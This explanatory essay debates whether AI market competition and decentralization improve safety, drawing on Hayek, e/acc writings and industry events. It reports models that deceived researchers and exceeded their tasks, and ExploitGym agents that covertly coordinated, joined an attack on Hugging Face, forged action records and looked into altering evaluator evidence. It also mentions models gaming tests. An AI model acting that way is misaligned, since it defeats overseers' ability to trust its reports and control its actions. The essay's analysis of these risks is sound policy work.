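# Can market competition and decentralization make AI safe?

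## What the dispute is about

Companies that develop artificial intelligence compete for customers, researchers and investment, and people who study AI disagree about whether that competition makes it safer. Market optimists argue that it does, because buyers prefer systems that behave well and having many developers keeps any single company or government from controlling a powerful technology. Pessimists expect competition to make AI more dangerous, because a developer that stops to test its model falls behind one that does not. The answer affects decisions such as whether governments should limit who may build the most capable models and whether rival companies should agree to slow down.

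### A delayed release

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was preparing to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and planned the new release for October. OpenAI then held the model back. In internal tests it had reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a milder account, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). She said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorized behaviour.

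OpenAI's customers could buy from Anthropic or Google instead, so a company with competitors like these has to guess what its customers will do while it runs more tests.

An optimist expects competition to favor safe AI systems. A firm that lets an AI system write its software does not want one that lies about what it has done, so a company that sells such a system will lose business. This pressure to improve or lose customers is called market discipline. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, sets out the conditions under which it works. The company must know how safe its product is. Buyers must care about safety and be able to judge it, either before release or from the harm the product does afterwards. Unsafe products then sell for less or not at all, and their makers also risk lawsuits, tighter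 regulation and damage to their reputation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for years therefore has a selfish reason to test its products.

A pessimist expects careful developers to lose customers to rivals, and Askell and colleagues explain how this could happen. Suppose that coming first is worth more to a developer than coming second, and second more than third. A developer that cuts its safety work gets faster and improves its expected place. This worsens everyone else's expected place, which gives them a reason to cut safety work too. Once all of them have done so, they stand in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier products. The usual name for this is a race to the bottom, and it leaves all the developers less safe than they would choose to be together. The argument depends on a real advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues concede that AI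 may not offer one, since latecomers can build on the leader's research and enter a market that is better understood.

OpenAI's decision fits either reading. A week before the announcement, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had entered government websites without authorization. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI could have delayed out of concern for customers, concern about Washington, or an expectation that rivals would slow down too.

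### The industry in December 2026

Few companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models in the United States. China has dozens of developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan. It is also a major source of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. At the start of December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public model, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). That comparison excludes unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more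 than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. The companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release.

### Competition, decentralization and diffusion

People on both sides often conflate competition, decentralization and diffusion, but each can exist without the others. Competition means that several sellers offer buyers a choice. Decentralization means that no single body decides what developers may build or sell. Diffusion means that many developers, users or countries have the capability itself.

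China has competition without much decentralization. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed their filing with the national internet regulator, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The filing is compulsory, as ChinaTechNews' *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026) explains, and the regulator's notice applies the requirement to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. Chinese buyers can choose among many services, but one regulator oversees all of them, so any mistake it makes in judging a risk applies to the whole market.

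Anthropic and OpenAI compete at the American frontier, but their strongest models have not diffused beyond the companies themselves. Mills found that some people inside and around the two companies want to make this permanent by reserving future frontier models for internal use. The companies could still compete by selling products and scientific work that depend on these models, without giving customers direct access to them.

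Diffusion can happen without competition. If a single public laboratory developed every advanced model and published the weights, everyone would have the capability but no choice of developer. University research comes close to decentralization without competition between sellers. Scientists choose their own topics and mostly sell nothing, although they respond to the demands of journals and grant-makers, as *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) points out.

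An argument about one of these three may not apply to the others. If customers punish bad products, that is a reason to want several sellers, but not a reason to publish model weights. The concern that a criminal will download a model and remove its safeguards is an argument against diffusion, but not against several companies selling access to models on their own servers.

### Two meanings of safety

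The word "safety" is also ambiguous. To a buyer, a safe AI system is one that reliably does what the buyer asked, without inventing facts or deleting the wrong files. In public debate, the word more often means avoiding large harm to everyone. That harm could come from attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, or from loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey commissioned by governments with contributions from more than 100 experts, discusses reliability and loss of control as separate risks.

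The safety that customers demand sometimes protects other people too. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. Drivers want good brakes for their own sake, but good brakes also protect pedestrians. The reported faults of GPT-6.1 Astra look similar. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and its behavior is also a small-scale loss of control. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that companies competing at tasks such as helping programmers could make AI more controllable as a by-product, even if none of them is thinking about public safety.

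A customer may be entirely satisfied with an AI product that harms someone else, for example when they use it to make a sexual image of a real person without consent. A model that has no customers can also cause harm. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Customers could punish a company for such an incident by leaving, but they had no chance to judge the model beforehand.

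The dispute depends in large part on how much the two kinds of safety overlap. If they overlap almost completely, ordinary customers protect the public by looking after themselves. If they overlap only a little, a market could produce excellent assistants and still leave the public exposed to harm.

### How markets can fail

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. The standard example is a factory that pollutes a river and harms the people downstream. A government can respond by taxing the pollution. Bryan and Teodoridis think AI is harder to deal with in this way because the kind and size of the harm keep changing as the technology develops, and a rule that fits today's systems may block the work that would make later ones safer.

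Hidden quality is a product feature that buyers cannot judge before purchase, and sometimes not even after use. Airline passengers cannot inspect the software that helps fly the plane, and they learn very little about it from a safe landing. Askell and colleagues argue that AI buyers are in much the same position, because even specialists struggle to explain a neural network's decisions. The seller may not know the quality of the product either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

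A safety cost is the money, time or capability that a developer gives up to make a system safer. For example, a speed limit on a self-driving car makes the car safer but the journey longer. OpenAI gave up an October launch, among other things, by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Some safety work pays for itself through sales or avoided lawsuits, and competition need not discourage it, so the dispute is about the safety work that doesn't pay for itself.

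A failure is recoverable if people can still learn from it and correct the cause afterwards. When a faulty kettle blows a fuse, the owner traces the fault to the kettle, replaces it and restores the power. Companies do much of their learning from failures like this, through complaints, refunds and better second versions. Askell and colleagues warn that waiting for failures leaves the public exposed if one is catastrophic or irreversible. They expect such failures to become more likely as people rely on more capable systems in more areas. They also note that a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost far more.

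Bengio and colleagues bring several of these problems together in the closest thing to an official account. They list four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk: market failures, gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers hold and outsiders lack, and slow or poorly coordinated institutions. Private companies have less reason to spend money on preventing a harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The law could restore that reason by making companies pay for the damage. It is unclear whether existing liability law can do this for AI, because the company that trained the model shares responsibility with the developers, deployers and users of the application.

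A developer such as OpenAI that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Governments may face the same choice if they believe other countries are skipping comparable precautions. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long run.

All this describes an incentive. Bengio and colleagues write that firms "may" face a disadvantage, and their account of market failures contains no estimate of how much safety work companies have dropped because of it. They also don't treat a concentrated industry as safe. A small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one of them can spread to everything built on it. More developers might reduce that danger, though perhaps by less than hoped, since different companies'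 models can share weaknesses.

### The two theses

Optimists argue that competition among many developers, together with wide access to what they build, will make AI safer than central control would, because buyers and rivals find and correct faults that a single authority would miss. Pessimists argue that competition will push developers to spend less on safety than they would if they decided together, and that much of the resulting harm will fall on people who cannot protect themselves by switching suppliers.

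Some optimists draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority can gather the scattered knowledge that good economic decisions need. Others belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress driven by markets. Some conservatives are also pessimistic about the market. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute rejects the libertarian advice to "trust the market, full stop" in *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026), written for a conservative debate series in the Washington Examiner. He asks for targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access.

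Someone could accept both theses, applying the first to product reliability and recoverable failures and the second to catastrophes that affect everyone. Evidence can help settle where each thesis applies, but it cannot settle how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to keep one government or company from controlling the technology. People who agree on every fact about markets may still disagree about that.

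## Hayek's knowledge argument applied to AI safety

Many optimists start from Hayek's claim that no central authority can gather scattered knowledge, which economists call the knowledge problem. Hayek was answering economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). The investor Marc Andreessen has used the same argument to defend the free development of AI. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek when it argued that a centralized intelligence would meet the same obstacle as a central planner, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek (DBx 2026).

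### Hayek's premises

Hayek developed the argument in an essay and two lectures, written over three decades. It has three premises.

1. Much useful knowledge is local, and some of it is tacit, meaning that the people who have it could not fully put it into words. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, separates scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty. An estate agent knows of opportunities that will soon be gone. Such facts cannot reach a planning board as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may decide what someone ought to do. The decision has to stay with the person on the spot.

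2. Prices tell that person what they need to know about everyone else. Suppose that somebody finds a new use for tin, or that a source of tin disappears. The price rises, and people who use tin economize or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, and their users adjust in turn. Hardly any of these people know what happened to the tin, and they don't need to.

3. Rivalry creates knowledge that nobody had before. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture that appeared in this English translation in 2002, Hayek points out that a race would be absurd if everyone knew the winner in advance. Markets are similar. Companies find out which goods people want and who can make them most cheaply by trying, and their rivals have to copy whatever works.

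Hayek drew the conclusion for policy in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). Someone who knows the rules of a ball game can predict what kinds of moves the players will make, but not the result, which depends on each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment. Economists can likewise foresee the general pattern of a market, but they do harm when they act as if they could also foresee particular events. Hayek wanted them to behave like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape an object to a plan.

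Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, describes Hayek's argument as two claims, that competition is the best way to use scattered knowledge and that it is the best way to create new knowledge. One claim could be true without the other. For example, a government might be unable to gather what shopkeepers know about their customers and still be good at funding research.

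### From tin to AI safety

In the AI version of the argument, nobody knows in advance which safety methods will work, so it is better to let many developers and users find out by trial than to have a regulator lock in one guess. Jeffrey Depp's *Certified Uncertain* (2026), written for the Committee for Justice, a Washington advocacy group, states the argument most fully.

Depp's argument starts with local knowledge. A laboratory can test whether an AI agent completes a defined task under controlled conditions, but it cannot list every way in which a hospital, a bank, a farmer or a criminal might combine the model with their own data and tools. A fault may come from the model, from the access a customer granted, or from another company's plug-in. The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists interested in philosophy, makes the same point about medicine. Its *When Decentralization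 Fails* argues that oncologists who use AI on their patients thereby produce the knowledge needed to govern it in cancer treatment, so a central regulator cannot have that knowledge beforehand.

When Hayek's argument is applied to AI, customers' reactions play the role that prices play in his tin example. The Daily Economy article *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* describes billions of queries and millions of corrections, after which a company fixes its product or loses users. In *Only Markets Can Regulate AI* (2026), Depp argues that this feedback adapts much faster than regulation can.

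Depp expects rival firms, by trying different model designs, controls and ways of releasing products, to discover safety techniques that nobody could have specified. Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* argues that a centralized project runs fewer experiments at once, and that its leaders select only the results whose value they can see.

On this view, a regulator can only require what was best practice in the past. The Daily Economy warns that a national standard written this early would preserve a few officials' misconceptions long after experience had refuted them. It cites American broadcasting, where federal frequency licensing left three networks in control until cable television grew up outside the licensing system. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public blames them for accidents but never sees the products they prevented.

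Instead, Depp would have each company make an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Customers, auditors and insurers could then challenge it. The government would enforce contracts and general laws, support voluntary standards and set its own terms as a buyer, but it would not decide which general-purpose models may go on sale.

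He also objects to licensing for a reason that does not depend on the knowledge problem. Unlike a start-up, a large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions of dollars in revenue, so safety rules may protect established companies from new competitors.

### A price for safety

The price of tin is a good signal because people who use tin don't need to know why it has become scarce, a point Hayek thought very significant. With AI safety, other people often do need to know the cause of a problem. If a developer learns only that a rival is losing customers, it cannot tell whether its own model has the same fault or how to repair it.

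The price of an AI system also reflects both everything buyers care about and what the system costs to provide. A company may charge more because its model writes better code or because chips have become expensive, so nobody can tell from the price how much buyers are paying for safety. When buyers can't see how safe a system is, their spending provides little information about its safety.

Insurance premiums are the closest thing to a price for safety. An insurer that covers a hospital's use of AI has to estimate how often the system will contribute to an injury, and it will charge more for a riskier system. Depp expects insurers to require safeguards for coverage, and the Cosmos Institute suggests that malpractice insurers could base premiums on whether doctors follow their profession's norms.

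But a premium reflects only the damage somebody expects to pay for. Depp opposes a special strict-liability regime for AI, which could make developers pay for harm without proof of negligence, because it might hold them responsible for misuse they could not foresee. He would keep liability for fault and foreseeable harm. That position leaves some damage out of the premium. Premiums also leave out disasters too large for the developer or its insurer to pay for.

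Where liability does apply, it can affect what companies discover. Depp cites a 2026 study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that medical-device companies introduced fewer new products in years when they were defending product-liability suits. The suits also prompted companies to develop safer devices.

People share much of what they know about AI safety through incident reports, research papers and published test results. Unlike prices, these can explain why something failed. But a company can learn about a fault in its model and tell no one, whereas nobody can buy tin without affecting the demand for it. Concern for its reputation might give the company a reason to disclose the fault, and economists have modeled when reputation has this effect.

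### Who has the knowledge

Hayek conceded that his argument depends on the kind of knowledge involved. He wrote in 1945 that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the experts. He thought scientific knowledge was a small part of the knowledge an economy needs, but it may be a much larger part of what AI safety requires.

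Some safety knowledge is local, like that of Hayek's shipper. A hospital may know that its night staff accept an AI system's suggestions without checking them, and the developer has no easy way to find out. But a finding about whether a training method makes models more honest may hold for many models in many places, and it won't be out of date next week. Hayek made a similar distinction in 1968, when he said that markets discover particular, temporary circumstances while science looks for general regularities. He regarded science as a discovery procedure too, which supports having many independent research groups but doesn't require them to sell rival products.

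Knowledge about the most capable models is often concentrated inside the companies that built them, as Depp's own main example shows. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and instructed them to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 7% contained some forged records of the agents' actions. The investigators spent six days on site but had no direct access to the main model or to some of the relevant infrastructure, and parts of the record were missing.

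Depp rightly concludes that the evaluators had a knowledge problem of their own, but it differed from the one Hayek described. Hayek's central planner fails because the knowledge is spread across millions of people and is hard to write down. One company held much of what the evaluators lacked and could have given them more access. An inspector with legal powers could have demanded that access.

The Cosmos Institute accepts a version of this distinction. It wants professional bodies, universities and open-source communities to govern how people use AI in their own fields, but thinks one or more governments need to coordinate the security of frontier model weights and the thresholds for some dangerous capabilities. It borrows this idea of layered governance from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. In eastern Spain, for example, irrigators'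 associations divide up the water within each canal, while a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between communities.

Hayek's argument also depends on the number of competitors. In his Nobel lecture, he said that competition produces certain results only among "a fairly large number of acting persons". Thousands of businesses can experiment with ways to use an AI model, but only a few companies can experiment with how to train one at the frontier. His argument is therefore stronger for the safety of applications than for that of the underlying models.

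### Trial and error without a second chance

People in a competitive market learn when their expectations turn out to be wrong. A company that expects its product to sell, for example, changes its plans when it doesn't. Hayek compared this to negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers its own correction. This process works only if people notice the error and can recover from the failure.

The Daily Economy claims that AI's errors "become visible instantly". It compares AI with electricity, which frightened people at first and became safe through experience. If faulty wiring burned down a house, the neighbors could learn from the fire. AI systems, however, may hide their errors. Some of the ExploitGym agents investigated how to alter the evidence their evaluators would inspect.

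A second defense of decentralization is that it limits the damage when a project fails. The Cosmos Institute argues that when centralized projects fail, they fail completely, whereas when one company fails, its competitors survive. This is true as long as the damage is confined to the failed company and its customers. If a single developer's mistake can harm everyone, more developers may mean more chances of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3%. With 30, it is about 26%, and competition would have to cut each developer's risk to about 0.1% to bring the total back to 3%.

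Some committed supporters of markets worry that markets will make AI dangerous. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a Chicago-trained economist who wrote a free-market textbook, argues that AI's existential risks are of a kind that markets handle badly, and that markets are probably leading the world toward an uncontrollable superintelligence.

Depp replies that government testing would not settle whether a model is safe, because no finite set of tests can prove that it will never misbehave. He is right, but the same is true of the tests a developer runs before releasing a model. Even if neither the government nor the developer can be certain that a model is safe, it still matters who decides how much risk to take.

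His practical advice is more helpful here. He wants developers to give agents only the permissions they need, release products in stages and design systems that fall back to a limited, recoverable state when something goes wrong. These measures would turn some dangerous trials into ones people can learn from. But they protect the public only if careless developers also adopt them, and customers give a developer little reason to do so when its mistakes mostly harm strangers.

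### The safety rules that Hayek accepted

Hayek himself did not think competition could do without safety rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), his book against central planning, he wrote that the law could ban certain poisonous substances or require special precautions in their use, limit working hours, and impose sanitary requirements, all without threatening competition. Such rules make production more expensive, and for Hayek the only question was whether the benefits in a particular case exceeded the social costs. But the rules had to affect all potential producers equally, and governments must not use them to control prices or quantities indirectly.

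He went further on what economists now call externalities. He argued that competition works well only if owners suffer for the damage their property does to other people. He thought owners cannot be made to do so for factory smoke and noise, or for some effects of deforestation and farming, so the price mechanism fails and direct regulation has to replace it. He also said the state should prevent fraud and deception, including the exploitation of ignorance. He insisted that none of this was a reason to suppress competition where it could function.

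These exceptions cover much of the dispute about AI. A rule that every frontier developer must test for dangerous capabilities resembles a rule requiring precautions with poisons. If criminals use a model to attack a water company, the company's customers are like people who live beside a smoky factory. A seller whose safety claims buyers cannot check is well placed to exploit their ignorance.

Other proposals would violate Hayek's conditions. He wanted entry into every trade to be open to all on equal terms, so he could hardly have approved of a cap on the number of companies that may train advanced models. An agreement among the leading developers to slow down also resembles something he disliked. In 1945 he described planning by organized industries as a halfway house between central planning and competition, about "which many people talk but which few like when they see it". Depp's point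 about compliance costs also partly applies here, since a rule worded identically for every developer can still burden a small one more.

A safety rule also need not prescribe a single method. According to Depp, the US Food and Drug Administration requires drug manufacturers to achieve consistent strength, quality and purity, but lets them choose among several ways of doing so. He wants AI companies to copy the engineering practice, but does not want an agency to have the power to approve their products. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The duty to report incidents adds to what people know. Depp fears that official codes and documentation will turn it into a bureaucratic exercise. That may happen, but it is a prediction about how agencies behave and does not follow from the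 knowledge problem.

Some libertarians have complained about Hayek's exceptions. Walter Block's *Hayek's Road to Serfdom* calls Hayek "lukewarm, at best" in his support for laissez-faire. Anyone who rejects all AI safety rules therefore needs a stronger argument than Hayek's. A planning board would have to know what millions of people want and what each of them can produce, but a regulator who bans a poison needs to know little more than that it is poisonous and what people could use instead.

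### Could AI do the planner's job?

Hayek's critics have long hoped that computers would solve the planner's problem. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and that Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". If planners lacked only processing power, AI could supply it.

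Brynjolfsson and Hitzig work out when AI would favor central control. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people who run its cafés. Each decides how much effort to invest before they divide the proceeds, and owning an asset helps a person bargain for a larger share. A manager who owns the café therefore has more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes to eat. If the manager cannot pass this knowledge on, and the café is useless without it, the model gives Hayek's result that the cafés create more value when the managers own them.

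AI could turn the manager's knowledge into data that the head office can own, and then the gains from coordination start to count. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction of the cafés multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort. Let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could earn without the head office. Central ownership is certain to create more value if

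λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager can earn half the return alone, α is 0.5 and coordination has to multiply the return by more than 2.5. If a manager can earn nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

A head office also has limited attention. If there are N cafés and it can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, a head office that can follow five cafés needs a λ of about 2.5, while one that can follow all ten needs only about 1.24. AI increases K, which makes central control easier to justify.

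Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their early evidence largely from retail. In the 1980s a central computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, single-store businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to about a third. That shift happened before modern AI, so it is at most evidence about older information technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions might stay local. One reason, which directly concerns safety, is that people can have an advantage in rare cases, where there is little training data and mistakes may matter most. They expect that advantage to shrink as AI improves.

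The usual answer is that Hayek's problem concerns the creation of knowledge, not computing power. DBx remarks that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. The Montreal Economic Institute's *Markets and Machines* argues that prices result from bargaining between buyers and sellers, so without the bargaining an AI planner would have no prices to work with. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, a working note from 2026, makes the same point about a shopkeeper's hunch about how much to stock, which comes from running a shop with something at stake. It adds that people would have a reason to mislead a system that used their data to allocate resources. A reply to Acemoglu from the University at Buffalo argues that a planning system would also have to predict what other AI systems would buy and sell.

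The working note records a good objection to its own view. Tacit knowledge may be a "god of the gaps" that shrinks each time an algorithm learns something people thought only a human could know. Another difficulty for AI safety is that a model may have a dangerous flaw before anyone buys it, and a tester could find that flaw without a market, whereas lithium has no price until people trade it. Only the risks that arise from how people use the model resemble Hayek's prices in this respect.

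The economist Daron Acemoglu agrees that AI would not rescue central planning. In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, he argued that even a planner with perfect data would have too much power. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and used it to extract grain during a famine that killed five million people. But Acemoglu also saw a problem for Hayek's followers, which is that AI markets might centralize information by themselves. He pointed to Google and Microsoft and imagined a large share of humanity relying on the same model. In that case, people who want decentralization may need regulation to get it.

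The industry has not developed quite as he feared, since Google now has strong rivals in the United States and China. But a few companies still handle much of the world's information. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025), which answers another essay by Acemoglu, objects that AI depends on a global production chain too complex for central regulation. That complexity would be a serious problem for a government that tried to run the chain, but requiring a safety test is a smaller task.

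Applied to safety, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's work poses a problem for the optimists. The headquarters in their model is a business that shares in the profits, so large companies may gain more from centralized knowledge than regulators do. As more of customers' experience is recorded on developers' servers, developers could come to know more about the risks of AI in use than customers do. Regulators can also use AI, but with the limits that the ExploitGym investigators met. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and the agents were sometimes unreliable.

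### The factual claims behind the argument

Hayek warned in 1968 that nobody can directly measure how well competition discovers things, because that would require knowing everything there was to discover, and then there would be no reason to compete. People can only compare societies that use competition with societies that don't. He also admitted that discovery by competition is costly, and asked readers to judge it against the available alternatives instead of an ideal. The same standard should apply to regulators, so showing that they would make mistakes is not enough to reject regulation.

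For competition to make AI safer in the way that Hayek's followers expect, several things have to be true:

- Buyers notice unsafe systems and stop buying them before the harm becomes large.
- Developers find out why their rivals' systems failed, although prices don't tell them.
- Enough developers try methods that really differ from one another.
- Most failures are recoverable, or harm only the company responsible and its customers.
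- Governments correct a bad safety rule more slowly than markets correct a bad safety practice.
- Regulators would know less than firms and would make worse decisions as a result.

Much of the argument depends on how regulators compare with firms, and advocates tend to assert that comparison rather than support it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, also by Depp, concludes that no level of government can regulate AI effectively. A developer surely knows more about its own models than an official does, but it may still make a worse decision for the public because it can profit from taking a risk it understands. A regulator that received incident reports from every developer would also know things that no single developer knows. How much it could learn depends on its staff and on its legal power to demand information, both of which a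 government can change.

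## The case that competition and diffusion protect people

Hayek's argument is about knowledge. The people who argue most loudly for fast, competitive AI development rely on it too, but they also make claims about safety and power, which need evidence of their own. They often run four of these claims together:

- Buyers will drop unreliable AI, so markets select for safe products.
- Many AI systems of similar power will keep one another in check.
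- Open models get more testers and give the public more defenders.
- A company or state with sole control of AI is a greater danger than AI itself.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the rest. A believer in market discipline, for instance, has no need of open weights.

### The origins of e/acc

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its public debut to May 2022, when a user called Beff Jezos announced it. In a 2023 conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Beff recalled working in physics and meeting bayeslord and a few other users in Twitter's audio rooms. They bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. In December 2023, Forbes identified Beff as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum-computing engineer who had co-founded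 the AI chip company Extropic, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022), the e/acc movement's founding text, argues that physics favors arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and that this tendency produced life, then intelligence, then organizations such as companies and states. In this account, organizations compete under capitalism, and resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilization. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and note that the philosopher Nick Land had emphasized the same idea in accelerationism's founding text. They want the market to find uses for new technologies. They think regulators' models are too simple for a chaotic system, and that corrupting a few people at the top of a hierarchy corrupts everything below them.

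Beff and bayeslord also use some mathematics. They prefer "higher variance" markets because of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which in a simple form is

change in average fitness = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness.

Suppose two companies each have half of a market. One stays the same size, and the other grows by 20% a year. The average growth factor is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the average rises by about 0.009 in the next year as the faster company gains share. If both companies grew at the same rate, the average would not change. Variety therefore speeds up selection. But fitness here means growth, so the formula applies equally to a company that grows by selling safer products and one that grows by skipping tests.

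### Buyers will drop unreliable AI

Marc Andreessen gave these ideas a much larger audience. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, alongside Hayek and Land. Andreessen relies on market discipline, and he gives "We don't care, because we don't have to" as the motto of monopolies and cartels, which he thinks escape that discipline.

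Unlike Andreessen, Verdon works out what this means for AI safety, in a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He argued that whoever deploys an AI system is, or should be, liable for what it does. Businesses with that liability would not buy unreliable products, so the developers of reliable models would grow. Customers would want proof of reliability, so independent auditors would appear without a law requiring them. When Fridman mentioned a proposal to devote a third of AI research funding to safety, Verdon called such a figure arbitrary and said companies would spend whatever they needed to perform in the market. He compared this market selection to the domestication of wolves, since people keep running the models that are useful to them, which over time makes models more like dogs.

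Verdon's argument, like that of Hayek's followers, depends on buyers noticing unsafe systems in time. It also requires that the harms that cost buyers money include the harms the public fears. Fridman objected that markets contain manipulation and bad information, and Verdon answered that this is why people need free speech and freedom of information. That is a good answer when someone outside the company knows about a fault and wants to talk about it, but it helps less when only the developer has seen the fault or nobody has found it yet.

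Verdon's market already relies on the state, because liability is a legal rule. He places liability on the deployer. If a hospital deploys a faulty system, the hospital pays and looks for another supplier. But if a thief uses an open-weight model to rob people, the thief is the deployer, and the developer may never lose a sale. The argument is therefore much stronger for products sold to legitimate businesses than for the open models he also wants to spread.

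In his manifesto, Andreessen includes "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign to demoralize society. But a company that expected its customers to punish unsafe AI would presumably hire people to do some of this work.

### Rival AIs will keep one another in check

OpenAI's 2015 founding statement, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The journalist Steven Levy asked the founders whether this would help a villain. Sam Altman replied that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as most humans are good and together contain the bad ones. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

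Verdon wants open models to stay close behind the leading companies so that nobody can dominate the market, a goal he calls an "adversarial equilibrium". He also doubts that AI will ever improve so fast that one developer leaves the rest behind, and describes progress as "one big exponential".

Whether competition can keep power balanced depends heavily on how AI grows, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. A sudden breakthrough is worse still, because its discoverer could use it to find all the other improvements first.

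A small calculation shows the difference. Let x be a developer's capability, and suppose it grows at a rate equal to x, which is exponential growth. A developer that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. Now suppose that better AI also speeds up AI research, so that x grows at a rate equal to x². Then

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t),

where x₀ is the starting capability. If the leader starts at 1.1 and its rival at 1, the leader is 22% ahead at time 0.5, 83% ahead at time 0.8 and 11 times as capable at time 0.9. Soon afterwards the formula gives the leader infinite capability. Verdon calls this a hyperbolic singularity and doesn't expect one. Real growth would run into limits first, but the lead might already be decisive.

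A lead of a few months can mean a large gap in capability when progress is fast. A developer six months behind has about 71% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only 25% if it doubles every three months.

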